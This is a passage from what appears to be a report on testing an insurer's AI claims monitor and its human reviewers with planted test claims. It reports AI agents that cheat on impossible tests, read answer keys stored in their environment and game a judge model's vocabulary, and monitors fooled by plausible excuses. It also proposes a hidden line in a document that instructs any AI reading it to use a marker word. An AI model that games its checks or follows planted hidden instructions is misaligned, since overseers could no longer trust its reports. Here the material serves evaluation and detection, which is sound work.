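Monitoring the distribution of scores is not enough if the scores are unrelated to the faults. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* gives an example in which an AI system in a testbed checked whether fictional manufacturers had recorded their expenses in the right period. For each run, it received a bundle of ten files, such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. The 100 bundles with errors covered five error types, including wrong totals and dates out of order, at four levels of difficulty. The researchers also ran a clean version of each of these bundles and clean bundles for 20 other companies, for a total of 220 runs.

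The monitors measured whether the values the system extracted matched the documents, how completely it filled in the fields, and how long each stage took. They did not check whether the accounts were right. They produced 10,453 findings, but the pattern of findings was the same for the clean and faulty versions.

The system had two broken connections. One component read every document as an invoice, even a bank statement. That alone produced about 46 findings per run, with or without a planted error. Another component should have compared the documents with one another, but it received none and passed everything. The system never reported an error in any document.

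If an insurer injected only faulty canaries into such a system and counted any finding as a catch, it would record a catch rate of 100%. Testing the clean twins as well would reveal the mistake. The insurer should therefore check that an alert identifies the planted fault, or at least that the clean twin doesn't trigger the same alert. A steady number of findings doesn't show that the system works either. The number hardly varied between runs because the system was broken in the same way every time.

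One monitor falsely reported missing documents in all 220 runs because the testbed's simulator had counted hidden files created by the Mac operating system. These reports made up 220 of the 243 findings that the method sent to people.

The system's defects hid the errors so completely because they affected every document in the same way. The researchers expect that a defect limited to long documents, for example, would leave errors in short ones detectable. An insurer's monitor may work much better, but it makes sense to repair broken connections before measuring a catch rate.

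### Monitors that are language models

A language model may change its verdict for reasons unrelated to the claim. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the research organisation RAND for testing models that grade AI outputs. The tool rewrites an answer so that it breaks the grading rules, and checks that the verdict changes. It also alters the layout, paraphrases the answer, makes it longer or shorter, or resubmits it unchanged, none of which should affect the verdict.

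None of the four models tested was reliable on all four sets of tasks. On one set, about threats to national security and public safety, the models on average recognised only half of the answers rewritten to break the rules. On student essays marked from 1 to 6, they gave the expected mark only 35% of the time after one kind of layout change. However, they gave the expected mark only 37.5% of the time on essays resubmitted unchanged, so the layout may have made little difference. Testers should always compare results after a harmless edit with results from resubmitting the same input unchanged.

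Most tests used about ten examples, and the models are older than today's best, so the figures are weak evidence about current monitors. The method is easier to reuse. The insurer could give a copy of its monitor the same lapsed-policy claim with a longer letter, a different layout or a politer customer, and see whether the score changes. A person should check the edited claims first. When the RAND tool added violations to 16 records of AI agents at work, reviewers had to correct 14 of them.

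A persuasive explanation can also mislead a monitor. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested language-model monitors on records of coding tasks in which an AI had cheated. The monitors detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on short programming problems, but only 42% to 65% on larger software projects. In one case, the coding model described its change as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted this explanation. If the insurer's AI explains its recommendations, the faulty canaries should include equally plausible explanations.

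### Impossible cases

Zhong and colleagues could be sure that the AI had cheated because any program that passed the tests had to violate the written instructions. They had changed the tests to contradict those instructions, for example by requiring the answer 3 where the instructions led to 2.

An impossible-case canary tests whether a system may have found the answer key. The key contains a deliberately wrong answer that nobody working from the case itself should reach. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports that AI agents achieved perfect scores by reading answer keys stored in their environment. Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that the agents were analyzing 47 contracts and that the honest score was 68%.

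If the insurer's monitor is an AI agent that can search company files, it could find the canary registry and read the answers. To test for this, the testers could take a sound claim that contains no signature and record "forged signature" as its right answer in the registry. If the monitor then raises an alert about a forged signature, it may have read the registry. The testers should keep a record of the true answer offline, so that nobody mistakes the deliberately wrong answer for an error in the canary.

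Such an alert is a reason to investigate, not proof of cheating. Wahi notes that coincidence, an ambiguous case or a scoring bug can produce the same result. A case meant to be impossible may also be solvable. Zhong and colleagues discarded 8.8% of one type of altered test for software projects because the original solution or the unchanged code could pass them. An expert should therefore attempt the case honestly before the testers use it.

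The absence of an alert is even weaker evidence, because a monitor might use stolen answers only on claims it finds difficult. Cheating can also depend heavily on the task. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of impossible tasks and 2.9% of another. The insurer should report impossible cases separately and leave them out of the catch rate, since their recorded answers are wrong.

### Monitors tuned to known canaries

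A monitor can also become overfitted to the canaries without access to the answers, because its developers will try to fix the misses that testers report. If they add a rule for burst-pipe claims under policies that lapsed less than a month earlier, the monitor will do well on the next canaries from that template, but it may still miss a fire claim under a policy that lapsed several months earlier.

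Automated tuning can have the same effect. In one of Wahi's examples, software revised an AI's instructions to improve its score from another model, the judge. The judge's approval rate for the AI's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the AI had adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The AI's precision at identifying defects did not change.

The FCA's results raise a similar doubt. Firms did better as the testing programme went on, which could mean that their screening improved or that they had learned to prepare for the test. The KPMG consultants advise firms to run their own tests beforehand, which is a good way to find real gaps but makes the regulator's results harder to interpret.

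The remedy is to withhold some scenarios from everyone who works on the monitor. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this with a scoring method that software revises automatically. They train it on ten reference items, then audit it against a separate set kept out of training. The insurer's testers could likewise divide new scenarios at random into a known set for the developers and a withheld set for themselves. If the monitor catches 95% of the known canaries and 70% of the withheld ones, the lower figure is the better estimate of how well it will catch new faults.

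Once the testers explain a miss in enough detail for the developers to fix it, that scenario belongs in the known set and the testers need a new withheld one. Even if the testers share only an overall score, using it to choose between versions tends to inflate the winner's score. Suppose the developers submit 20 versions, each with a true catch rate of 80%, and the insurer keeps whichever does best on 40 withheld canaries. The winner will typically catch 36 of them, or 90%, by luck alone. The testers should measure the chosen version again with scenarios they have never used, and those canaries must look enough like real claims that the model doesn't recognise the test.

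## Testing human reviewers

A person reviews each claim that the monitor flags and may approve it anyway. If reviewers catch few of the canaries, the testers need to know why, because tired reviewers need a different remedy from reviewers who trust the AI too much.

### Why reviewers miss errors

American Banker reports that Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safeguards. The most common answer, chosen by 34%, was automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. In the same article, the consultant Leigh Coney explains that experts judge familiar work by its pattern, so they may not look more closely at a wrong answer that has the usual structure and a professional tone. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that people become complacent about agents that are right most of the time, which can make those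 agents harder to oversee than unreliable ones.

Expertise may not help reviewers much in catching an AI's errors. In experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas, doctors seemed no better than lay people at spotting an AI's misclassifications, according to Digital Health Insights. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. An insurance reviewer with the same habit would do well on faulty canaries but might reject too many sound ones.

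Fatigue and time pressure also matter. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) explains that under EU rules, airport screeners should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch, then do something else for at least ten. The insurer can't copy that limit, because one claim takes 20 minutes. At that pace, 100 claims fill more than 33 hours of a reviewer's week, which leaves little time for a difficult one. Since canaries arrive at random times, the testers can eventually compare catch rates early and late in the day.

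### An experiment with teachers

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), the clearest recent test of automation bias, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review one piece of student work each. Teachers saw which of the student's five answers were correct, along with a mark of 5 out of 10. Some reviewed work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others reviewed work with only one, which deserved a 2, so the mark they saw was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers randomly told teachers that either a colleague or an AI had given the mark, then asked them for their own.

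| Error in the proposed mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers who saw the AI label ended up 22% further from the fair mark than those in the colleague group. The colleague group was off by 1.38 points on average, and the adjusted difference between the groups was 0.30 points. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. The effect is modest either way, since a teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points off. On average, teachers in both groups removed roughly half of the error.

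The label made no clear difference to lenient errors. The confidence interval for that comparison is wide enough to include an effect of 0.30, but an analysis combining the two cases found that the label mattered more for harsh marks.

For the insurer, a harsh error is a wrong refusal. If claims reviewers also take strictness as a sign of competence, they will let too many wrong refusals stand. This is another reason to report the catch rates for wrong refusals and wrong payments separately. The testers also shouldn't rely on asking reviewers whether they trust the AI. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*) that the teachers rated the AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague but still deferred to its harsh marks.

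The experiment was a survey with a single exercise, and the list of correct answers made the error easy to find. Claims reviewers work through a queue and must find errors themselves. Goulas and colleagues note that such conditions could make people rely on the AI more or think more independently.

### Rare faults

People also miss faults because they seldom see any, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In experiments by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* points out that even trained radiologists and airport security officers are subject to the effect.

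A fall in the catch rate can reflect a change in the reviewer's threshold or a loss of ability. Imagine that every claim arouses some degree of suspicion, and that the reviewer rejects those above a certain threshold. A reviewer who hardly ever sees a fault may raise the threshold and approve claims that would once have seemed doubtful. Alternatively, the reviewer may lose some of the ability to tell faulty claims from sound ones. Psychologists measure that ability, called sensitivity, as:

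$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. In this made-up example, both changes reduce the catch rate to 50%, but the false-alarm rates differ.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 84% | 16% | 2 |
| With a higher threshold | 50% | 2.3% | 2 |
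| With less ability | 50% | 16% | 1 |

The insurer therefore needs sound canaries to diagnose a low catch rate. The team sees 60 of them in three weeks, and will probably reject one or two if reviewers have raised their thresholds, or about ten if they have lost ability. Lost ability requires training, clearer documents or more time per claim, while a raised threshold requires changing what reviewers expect to see.

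In visual search, people miss rare targets mainly because their threshold for reporting one rises. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, and their sensitivity didn't change significantly. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a sign that journals may have favoured striking results, so the true shift could be smaller. All of these studies used visual search, which differs from reading a policy and a repair bill, but it would be surprising if the effect didn't occur there too.

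The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, including slowing searchers' responses and having them work in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and that these also increased false alarms.

### Threat image projection

Airports use a similar remedy during live work. Threat image projection, which dates back at least two decades, adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. This tests screeners and increases how often they see a threat.

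The system uses a library of prerecorded X-ray images. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, each library held about 1,000 images, about 600 of them of bombs, and showed every item from four angles. When a real bag passes through the machine, the software occasionally inserts one of these images at a random position in the picture of the bag. It has to match the item's colour and brightness to the overlapping objects and sharpen the edges of both the item and the bag in the same way, and the resulting composites don't always look real.

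A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projected image. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the projection, since the bag could still contain a real weapon. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. If the screener passes a bag with a projected weapon, the system records a miss.

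Screeners usually catch most of the projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues report a hit rate of 88% and cite earlier studies with rates of about 80% and 90%. At many airports, under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take remedial training and pass an image-interpretation test before screening again. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

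There is reasonable evidence that the scores reflect how well screeners detect real prohibited items. Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry such items through the checkpoint, and found that a screener's score predicted the result. An earlier study they cite found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

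The evidence that projection improves detection is thinner. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which threat detection rose at airports that had adopted the system, compared with airports that hadn't. The airports may have differed in other ways, and outsiders can't easily check because the performance data are classified. In 2016, GAO reported that some US airports had not submitted their results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. US officials also told GAO that they did not systematically analyse test results for national trends.

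Becker and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory. Students looked for a letter T among similar shapes in 250 ordinary trials, 10% of which contained a T. The researchers then mixed in 50 extra trials that all contained a T, and pointed it out after each response. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, without more false alarms. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every extra trial contained the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other.

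If claims reviewers respond in the same way, a programme full of lapsed policies will teach them to check dates but won't make them better at spotting inflated bills. Their catch rate would then rise faster on canaries than on real faults. The laboratory also added a much larger share of test cases than an insurer could. Its extra trials raised prevalence from 10% to 25%, while the insurer's canaries raise it from 1% to about 3%. Another option is to have two people check each case. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, though a second reviewer for every claim would double the insurer's costs.

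### Phishing simulations

Companies also test their employees with fake scam emails, and usually give a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link. The evidence on these lessons is discouraging. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analysed eight months of simulations at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The centre randomly assigned 19,789 employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group that saw only an error page after clicking.

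Phishing training reduced the odds of clicking on a fake email by 9.5% and the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. A message about an Outlook password got clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy got clicks from 30.8%. By the end of the study, 56% of the employees had clicked at least once.

One likely reason is that people hardly looked at the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were later about 19% less likely to click than those who received one but didn't finish it, though they may have been more careful people to begin with. Repeatedly completing a static page of advice was associated with more clicking, perhaps because only people who keep failing get the page repeatedly.

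Other studies disagree about the size and direction of the effect. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees, found that such training didn't help and could make people more susceptible. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a 52% drop in susceptibility within six to eight months, but acknowledges that other factors may have contributed. The San Diego study deserves more weight because it had a randomised control group.

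The study's results may understate how much feedback could help the insurer, because opening email is incidental to hospital staff's work, whereas checking claims is the reviewers' main job. But the study is a good reason not to assume that a message after each missed canary will improve reviewers' work. The insurer can test this by giving five reviewers feedback the next day and the other five only after 12 weeks. Each group would see about 120 faulty canaries in that time, enough to detect a difference of roughly 12 percentage points or more. Reviewers who get feedback may talk to those who don't, which would make any difference look smaller.

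### Intercepting a canary and telling the reviewer

The testers have to decide when to tell reviewers that they approved a faulty canary. A message that appears as soon as the reviewer clicks "approve" is the most vivid, but it leaves no chance to reconsider. If reviewers can recall an approval until the nightly payment run, the testers should wait for the run and count a recalled approval as a catch, because a real payment would have been stopped too. They can send the message the next morning. Intercepting the approval with an immediate message suits work in which approval takes effect at once, such as the doctors' emails in the proposal for reliance drills.

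The message should be short and ask the reviewer to do something, since few people read a page of advice. For the lapsed-policy claim, it might read:

> The water-damage claim you approved yesterday at 2:15 p.m. was a test, and no money left the company. The policy lapsed on March 3 and the pipe burst on March 17. Please open the policy record and mark the lapse date. If you think your approval was right, press "Dispute" and an expert will look at the claim. Your manager will not see this result.

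The "Dispute" button matters because the testers' answer may be wrong. Reviewers should also be told about faults they caught and sound canaries they refused, but not about every sound canary they approved. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial was associated with a larger threshold shift, probably because most of it confirmed that nothing was wrong. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback on test trials, especially missed ones, because people who never learn that a target was present won't adjust their expectations.

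Feedback also reveals the template to the reviewer. The tool won't show the same reviewer that template again for three months, but colleagues may hear about it. If the first reviewers to see a template catch it 50% of the time and later ones 80%, reviewers have probably told each other about it, and the testers should retire it.

### Recording time and reasons

The claims system should record when a reviewer opens a claim, which documents they open and when they decide. It has to record this for real claims too, or reviewers could use the recording to identify the canaries. The documents a reviewer opened are more informative than the time they spent. A reviewer who spent 20 minutes on a claim may have been on the phone for 15 of them, but one who never opened the policy record cannot have checked the lapse date there. If reviewers open the record and still approve the claim, the testers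 should look at how the screen displays the date.

When a reviewer rejects a faulty canary, their stated reason shows whether they found the planted fault. The insurer can ask for a reason with every rejection, which customers will expect anyway. Asking for one with every approval would take more than eight hours a week at 30 seconds a claim, so it is more practical to ask for a random tenth of approvals. Reviewers should write the reason before they learn that the claim was a test.

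Coney suggests that reviewers also rate their confidence before and after checking the AI's work. High confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency. A few ratings from each reviewer per week would be enough to show a pattern across the team over several months.

### Reviewers who delegate to an AI

A reviewer under pressure may paste the claim into a chatbot and copy its answer. One AI system is then checking another, and both may miss the same errors. The reviewer may also have sent a customer's details to an outside company. There is little published guidance on detecting this, so the following methods are suggestions.

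The records may already contain clues. A reviewer's reasons may quote a document they never opened in the viewer, or decisions may take four minutes whether the file has three pages or 60. Neither is proof, since the reviewer may have printed the file or be fast.

Testers can also design canaries to detect reviewers who delegate their work to a chatbot. They give a batch of faulty claims to several popular chatbots and keep the claims on which the chatbots make the same distinctive mistake, such as treating the date of a renewal letter as the date of renewal. A careful person should be able to find the fault. If a reviewer repeatedly gives the chatbots' mistaken reason and colleagues don't, it is plausible that the reviewer is using a chatbot. Testers need to repeat the selection when new models appear, because those models may not make the same mistakes.

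More aggressively, the testers could hide a line of text in a document that tells any AI reading it to use an unusual word, then look for that word in the reviewer's reason. A good model may ignore the line or warn the reviewer about it, and screen-reading software may read it aloud to a blind employee. The insurer's own AI must not receive the document. The authorisation would have to cover this method specifically, and the staff notice should say that the insurer checks for undeclared AI use.

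It is better to start with a clear rule on chatbot use. If reviewers find a chatbot useful for summarising long files, the insurer can provide an approved one inside the claims system and log its use. The testers can then compare the catch rate with and without it, although reviewers may use it mainly for difficult claims, which would skew the comparison.

### Stress, blanket rejection and unfair scores

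Some reviewers will find the tests stressful. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which phishing simulations increased stress and made people less confident in their abilities, but also interviews in which employees welcomed the practice. UC San Diego Health assured its staff that the results would not affect their employment. The insurer's authorisation contains a similar promise, which managers have to keep. The testers should avoid claims about dead children or serious injuries when a claim about a burst pipe would test the same skill. If a reviewer asks for a pause after a bereavement or a bad week, the testers can remove that person from the draw without asking for details.

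Anxious reviewers may also start to reject anything doubtful. Suppose that before the tests they catch 50% of faults and wrongly refuse 2% of sound claims, and that afterwards they catch 75% and wrongly refuse 10%. The catch rate looks much better, but sensitivity has hardly changed:

$$z(0.50) - z(0.02) \approx 2.1 \qquad z(0.75) - z(0.10) \approx 2.0$$

The reviewers have only lowered their threshold for refusing a claim. Each week they stop two or three more of the ten real faults, but wrongly refuse about 79 more of the 990 sound claims. That might be acceptable if a refusal meant a quick second look, but not if it meant a rejection letter to a customer with a flooded kitchen. The testers should therefore report false alarms alongside catches and watch the rejection rate on real claims. Reviewers also need a third button, "unsure", that sends the claim to a senior colleague. The testers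 should count these referrals separately, because a reviewer who refers every claim leaves all the decisions to that colleague.

Paying reviewers a bonus for each fault they catch would make blanket rejection worse, because a reviewer who loses nothing for a false alarm has an incentive to reject everything. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* did find that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets in a laboratory search task.

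Individual scores can be unfair even when nobody intends to punish anyone. In the phishing study, the vacation email fooled 17 times as many recipients as the password email, so a ranking of employees after one month would mostly have reflected which email each received. The insurer's reviewers see about two faulty canaries a week, far too few for differences in difficulty to average out. Over several months, the tool can give every reviewer the same templates in a different order, so that the testers compare reviewers only on claims they have all seen.

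Even after a fair comparison, testers can blame the wrong person. Passi and Singh warn that people who oversee AI without enough time, authority or information become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures that others caused. Before discussing a missed canary with a reviewer, the testers should check whether the screen showed the evidence and how many claims were waiting. They should also check whether colleagues missed the same fault, because if seven out of ten reviewers approved the inflated repair bill, coaching one of them won't help the other six.

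## Reading the results and acting on them

Every canary has a right answer, but reviewers don't always reply with a plain yes or no. They may reduce a payment by too little, pass the claim to a senior colleague, or leave it open while they wait for a document. The testers should decide how to score each kind of response before they inject the first canary, because if they write the rules afterwards, they will already know which version makes the team look better.

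### Scoring rules

The insurer needs two scores for each faulty canary, one for the reviewer and one for the workflow. If a reviewer presses "unsure" and a senior colleague rejects the claim, the workflow has stopped the fault even though the reviewer didn't find it.

| Reviewer's response to a faulty canary | Score for the reviewer | Score for the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects it and names the planted fault | Catch | Catch |
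| Rejects it for some other reason | Stopped, fault not found | Catch |
| Reduces the payment, but not to the right amount | Partial catch | Miss, with the overpayment recorded |
| Refers it to a senior colleague | Referral | Depends on the colleague's decision |
| Asks for a document and leaves it open | Undecided | Catch if the claim stays blocked, miss if the system releases it |
| Approves it | Miss | Miss, unless a later check stops it |

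Suppose the repair bill is $8,100, the right amount is $1,800, and the reviewer approves $4,000. The reviewer has removed about 65% of the excess, but the insurer would still overpay by $2,200. Recording the result as simply a "catch" or a "miss" would hide either the overpayment or the fact that the reviewer noticed something. Houston's forensic laboratory had a similar partial result when an analyst copied text messages from a phone by hand and captured only part of them. Hundl and colleagues count the case as satisfactory, but the laboratory rewrote its instructions for manual extraction.

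A canary with no result needs its own category, because the logs may show it as completed. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) examined a test of AI models that should have produced 300 report files. Going by the logs, 299 were produced, but two of those files were empty. The insurer should count the decisions returned rather than log entries marked "completed".

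The way testers count referrals can change a catch rate considerably. Suppose reviewers see 80 faulty canaries in four weeks, reject 52, refer 12 and approve 16, and the senior colleagues reject all 12 referrals. The workflow has stopped 64 of the 80, or 80%. The reviewers' own catch rate is 65% if testers count referrals as misses, about 73% if they count each as half a catch, and 76% if they leave them out.

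An AI system's score can be higher when a test leaves out answers that contain nothing to check. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) tested whether an AI that looks for security flaws cited only code it had actually seen. One version scored 72%, but that score left out 8 of its 80 answers because they cited nothing. Counting those as failures lowered the score to 65%.

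### Houston's inconclusive answers

Forensic scientists have argued for years about how to count "cannot decide", and Houston's blind firearms tests show how much the results depend on that choice. Firearms examiners compare the marks on fired bullets and cartridge cases to judge whether they came from the same gun. They can answer yes (an identification), no (an elimination) or "inconclusive". *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) covers 51 mock cases from December 2015 to June 2021, in which examiners made 570 determinations. None was unsatisfactory. Examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun.

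However, they answered "inconclusive" in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a definite true answer, or 42.5%. Neuman and colleagues report 40.3% because their total of 558 includes 29 items that were unsuitable or insufficient for comparison.

The error rate depends on what the scorer does with those 225 answers. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, set out four formulas, which give these results for Houston:

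| Treatment of "inconclusive" | Error rate, same gun (386 comparisons) | Error rate, different guns (143 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | 0% |
| Left out | 0% of the remaining 267 | 0% of the remaining 37 |
| Half an error | 15% | 37% |
| Error | 31% | 74% |

Excluding the inconclusive answers keeps the error rate at zero but removes most of the evidence about different guns. With 37 comparisons left, by the rule of three, the true error rate could be as high as about 8%. The uncertainty is greater than that because the same bullet can appear in several comparisons.

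The laboratory has a reasonable defence. It deliberately submitted difficult evidence, including bullets from Glock pistols, which mark bullets poorly. Examiners were inconclusive on 62% of bullet comparisons but only 22% of cartridge-case comparisons, where there are more marks to examine. Neuman and colleagues argue that forcing a yes or no could produce real errors, and they compare an inconclusive answer to the detection limit of a chemical test. They also accept that an inconclusive answer could indicate an error in the process and should be examined.

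Critics worry that "inconclusive" can hide mistakes. Dorfman and Valliant (2022), in *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis*, discuss a large study for the FBI in which examiners wrongly matched 20 of 2,842 pairs of bullets from different guns, an error rate of 0.7%. If every inconclusive answer were counted as an error, the rate would be 66.2%. Dorfman and Valliant conclude that such studies can only put bounds on the error rate, partly because examiners who know they are in a study may not use "inconclusive" as they do at work. They recommend objective measurements or blind tests within ordinary casework. Houston's tests are blind, so the concern about examiners' behavior applies less to them, but they still don't show which of the 225 answers were justified. An inconclusive answer can also deprive a defendant of useful evidence when the bullets came from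 different guns.

Swofford, Lund and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology offer the most practical solution in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (2024). They point out that a method that always answered "inconclusive" would make no errors but would be useless. They recommend publishing how often each answer occurs for each true state, and separately assessing whether the examiner followed the procedure in giving it. The insurer can likewise report how often faulty and sound canaries are approved, rejected and referred, and write down when a referral is appropriate. Those rules would let a reviewer refer a claim because a document is missing, but not refer the lapsed-policy claim when both dates are on the screen.

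The pattern of referrals can show where to look for the cause. Suppose reviewers refer 20% of canaries. If two of the ten reviewers refer everything and the others nothing, the cause lies with those two. If all ten refer the same fifth of the canaries, those claims are probably ambiguous. Luby and Kadane measure this with a ratio, which for the insurer would be:

$$r = \frac{\text{variance between reviewers}}{\text{variance between reviewers} + \text{variance between canaries}}$$

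A fingerprint study attributed only 6.5% of the inconclusive answers on matching prints to the examiners. In the FBI bullet study, the figure was 74% for bullets from different guns, among examiners who sometimes ruled out a match on fine detail. The insurer would need several months of results to use this ratio, because most of the variation between reviewers is chance when each has had only a handful of canaries.

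### When the test is wrong

Scoring by the answer key alone would have recorded an error against the Houston analyst who correctly reported the contaminant in the cocaine sample. When an analyst failed to detect PCP on the resubmitted cigarette, a supervisor reanalysed the samples from both submissions to confirm the results.

The correct answer to a test can also get lost. Houston's staff marked some test bullets with an ultraviolet pen to record which gun had fired them. In 12 comparisons, the mark had rubbed off or nobody had made one, and the section's manager couldn't establish the correct answer afterwards. Neuman and colleagues left those comparisons out. They also acknowledge that staff didn't always record in advance which items they expected to be inconclusive. Without that record, it is easy to excuse a disappointing answer later.

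The insurer should therefore require a check before anyone treats a missed canary as a reviewer's mistake. As in the check before injection, an expert decides the claim without seeing the key. This time, the expert uses the file exactly as the reviewer saw it and doesn't know what the reviewer decided. If the expert disagrees with the key or finds the claim ambiguous, the testers mark the canary void. The automatic message can still go out the next morning, because it invites the reviewer to dispute the miss.

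The expert should also check a random selection of catches. If the testers look for faulty keys only among the misses, every one they find will raise the catch rate. For example, voiding four of the 16 misses would raise it from 80% to 84%, while any faulty keys among the 64 catches would still be counted.

Canary tests that turn out to be void belong in the records too. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a study of language models as observers, includes a register of everything that was excluded and why. In one entry, all 100 requests received replies, but there was no usable result because a setting had never reached the model. A register like this helps readers tell whether a result was excluded because the test didn't work or because somebody didn't like the result.

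### Estimating the real faults that got through

The insurer cares about canaries mainly because of the real faults that nobody notices. Over the same four weeks, its reviewers and their senior colleagues stopped 64 of 80 faulty canaries and 32 real faults. If real faults are as easy to catch as canaries, the catch rate is the same for both, which gives the total number of real faults, *R*:

$$\frac{32}{R} = \frac{64}{80} \qquad\text{so}\qquad R = \frac{32 \times 80}{64} = 40$$

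Eight real faults were therefore missed. But if the true catch rate for real faults is only 60%, the total is:

$$R = \frac{32}{0.6} \approx 53$$

In that case about 21 got through, more than twice as many, although the canary results are exactly the same.

This method comes from software testing in the 1970s, where it is called error seeding. A programmer hides known errors in a program, and the share of these that testers find indicates how many of the original errors remain. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to H. D. Mills, who adapted it from wildlife research. Biologists catch some fish, tag them, release them and count the tagged fish in the next catch.

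Chance makes the estimate less precise than it looks. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to calculate confidence limits for Mills's method. For the insurer, a rough range is 34 to 49 real faults, of which 2 to 17 were missed. The range includes every total at which the catch rates for canaries and real faults don't differ significantly. It still assumes that both kinds of fault are equally easy to catch.

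The Air Force report calls its assumption that the process basically works "rash". Its simplest model treats every error as equally easy to find, but the report warns that some errors may consistently resist discovery. The testers' estimate would then cover only the easier errors and be too low. For the insurer, faults that no reviewer could recognise would not be among the 32, however many there were. The method also assumes that reviewers treat canaries as real claims, that the testers count real and planted faults by the same rules, and that planting one fault doesn't affect another.

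*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* found mixed support, in an experiment with real software, for the idea that planted and original errors are roughly comparable. The experiment used 17 independently written programs that did the same job. Researchers produced 408 versions with one planted error each and measured how long each program ran before it failed. Both planted and original errors varied widely in difficulty, which supported the idea. But errors of the same type weren't equally hard to find, and a planted error occasionally corrected an original one. Few studies have compared such estimates with the number of defects that actually remained, according to *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content*. The insurer should treat the 40 as one scenario and publish the 53 beside it.

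### A second review of real claims

The insurer can test the main assumption by having senior staff reassess a random sample of real claims on which reviewers accepted the AI's recommendation. Any fault that reviewers missed is in a recommendation they accepted. Reviewers accept about 3,900 recommendations in four weeks, so 8 missed faults would be 0.2% of those recommendations and 21 would be 0.5%.

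Missed faults are so rare that a small sample is almost useless. A sample of 200 claims would contain none about 66% of the time if the catch rate on real claims is 80%, and 34% of the time if it is 60%. In a sample of 2,000, the insurer would expect about four missed faults at the 80% catch rate and about 11 at 60%. Seven or more would turn up about 12% of the time in the first case and 91% in the second. At 100 claims a week, reviewing the larger sample takes 20 weeks and roughly one full-time reviewer. The insurer could save time by sampling more heavily from large or unusual claims, as long as it corrects for this when calculating the totals.

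The second reviewer shouldn't see the first decision. Of Houston's first 40 blind verifications, 8 led to a consultation because the two examiners disagreed. In an ordinary case, the second examiner can see the first one's conclusions. Neuman and colleagues found only one documented consultation over a difference of opinion among the 51 mock cases. The laboratory adopted its current consultation policy only in 2018, and the cases may have differed in difficulty, but the contrast is large enough to justify hiding the first decision. The insurer should hide the AI's recommendation as well.

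Senior staff also miss faults, and may miss the same ones as everyone else, so the second review gives only a minimum count of the faults that the first reviewers missed. If the senior staff find seven or more, the testers should stop assuming that canaries are as hard to catch as real faults. They can then build new canaries from copies of the claims that the first reviewers got wrong.

### Turning results into decisions

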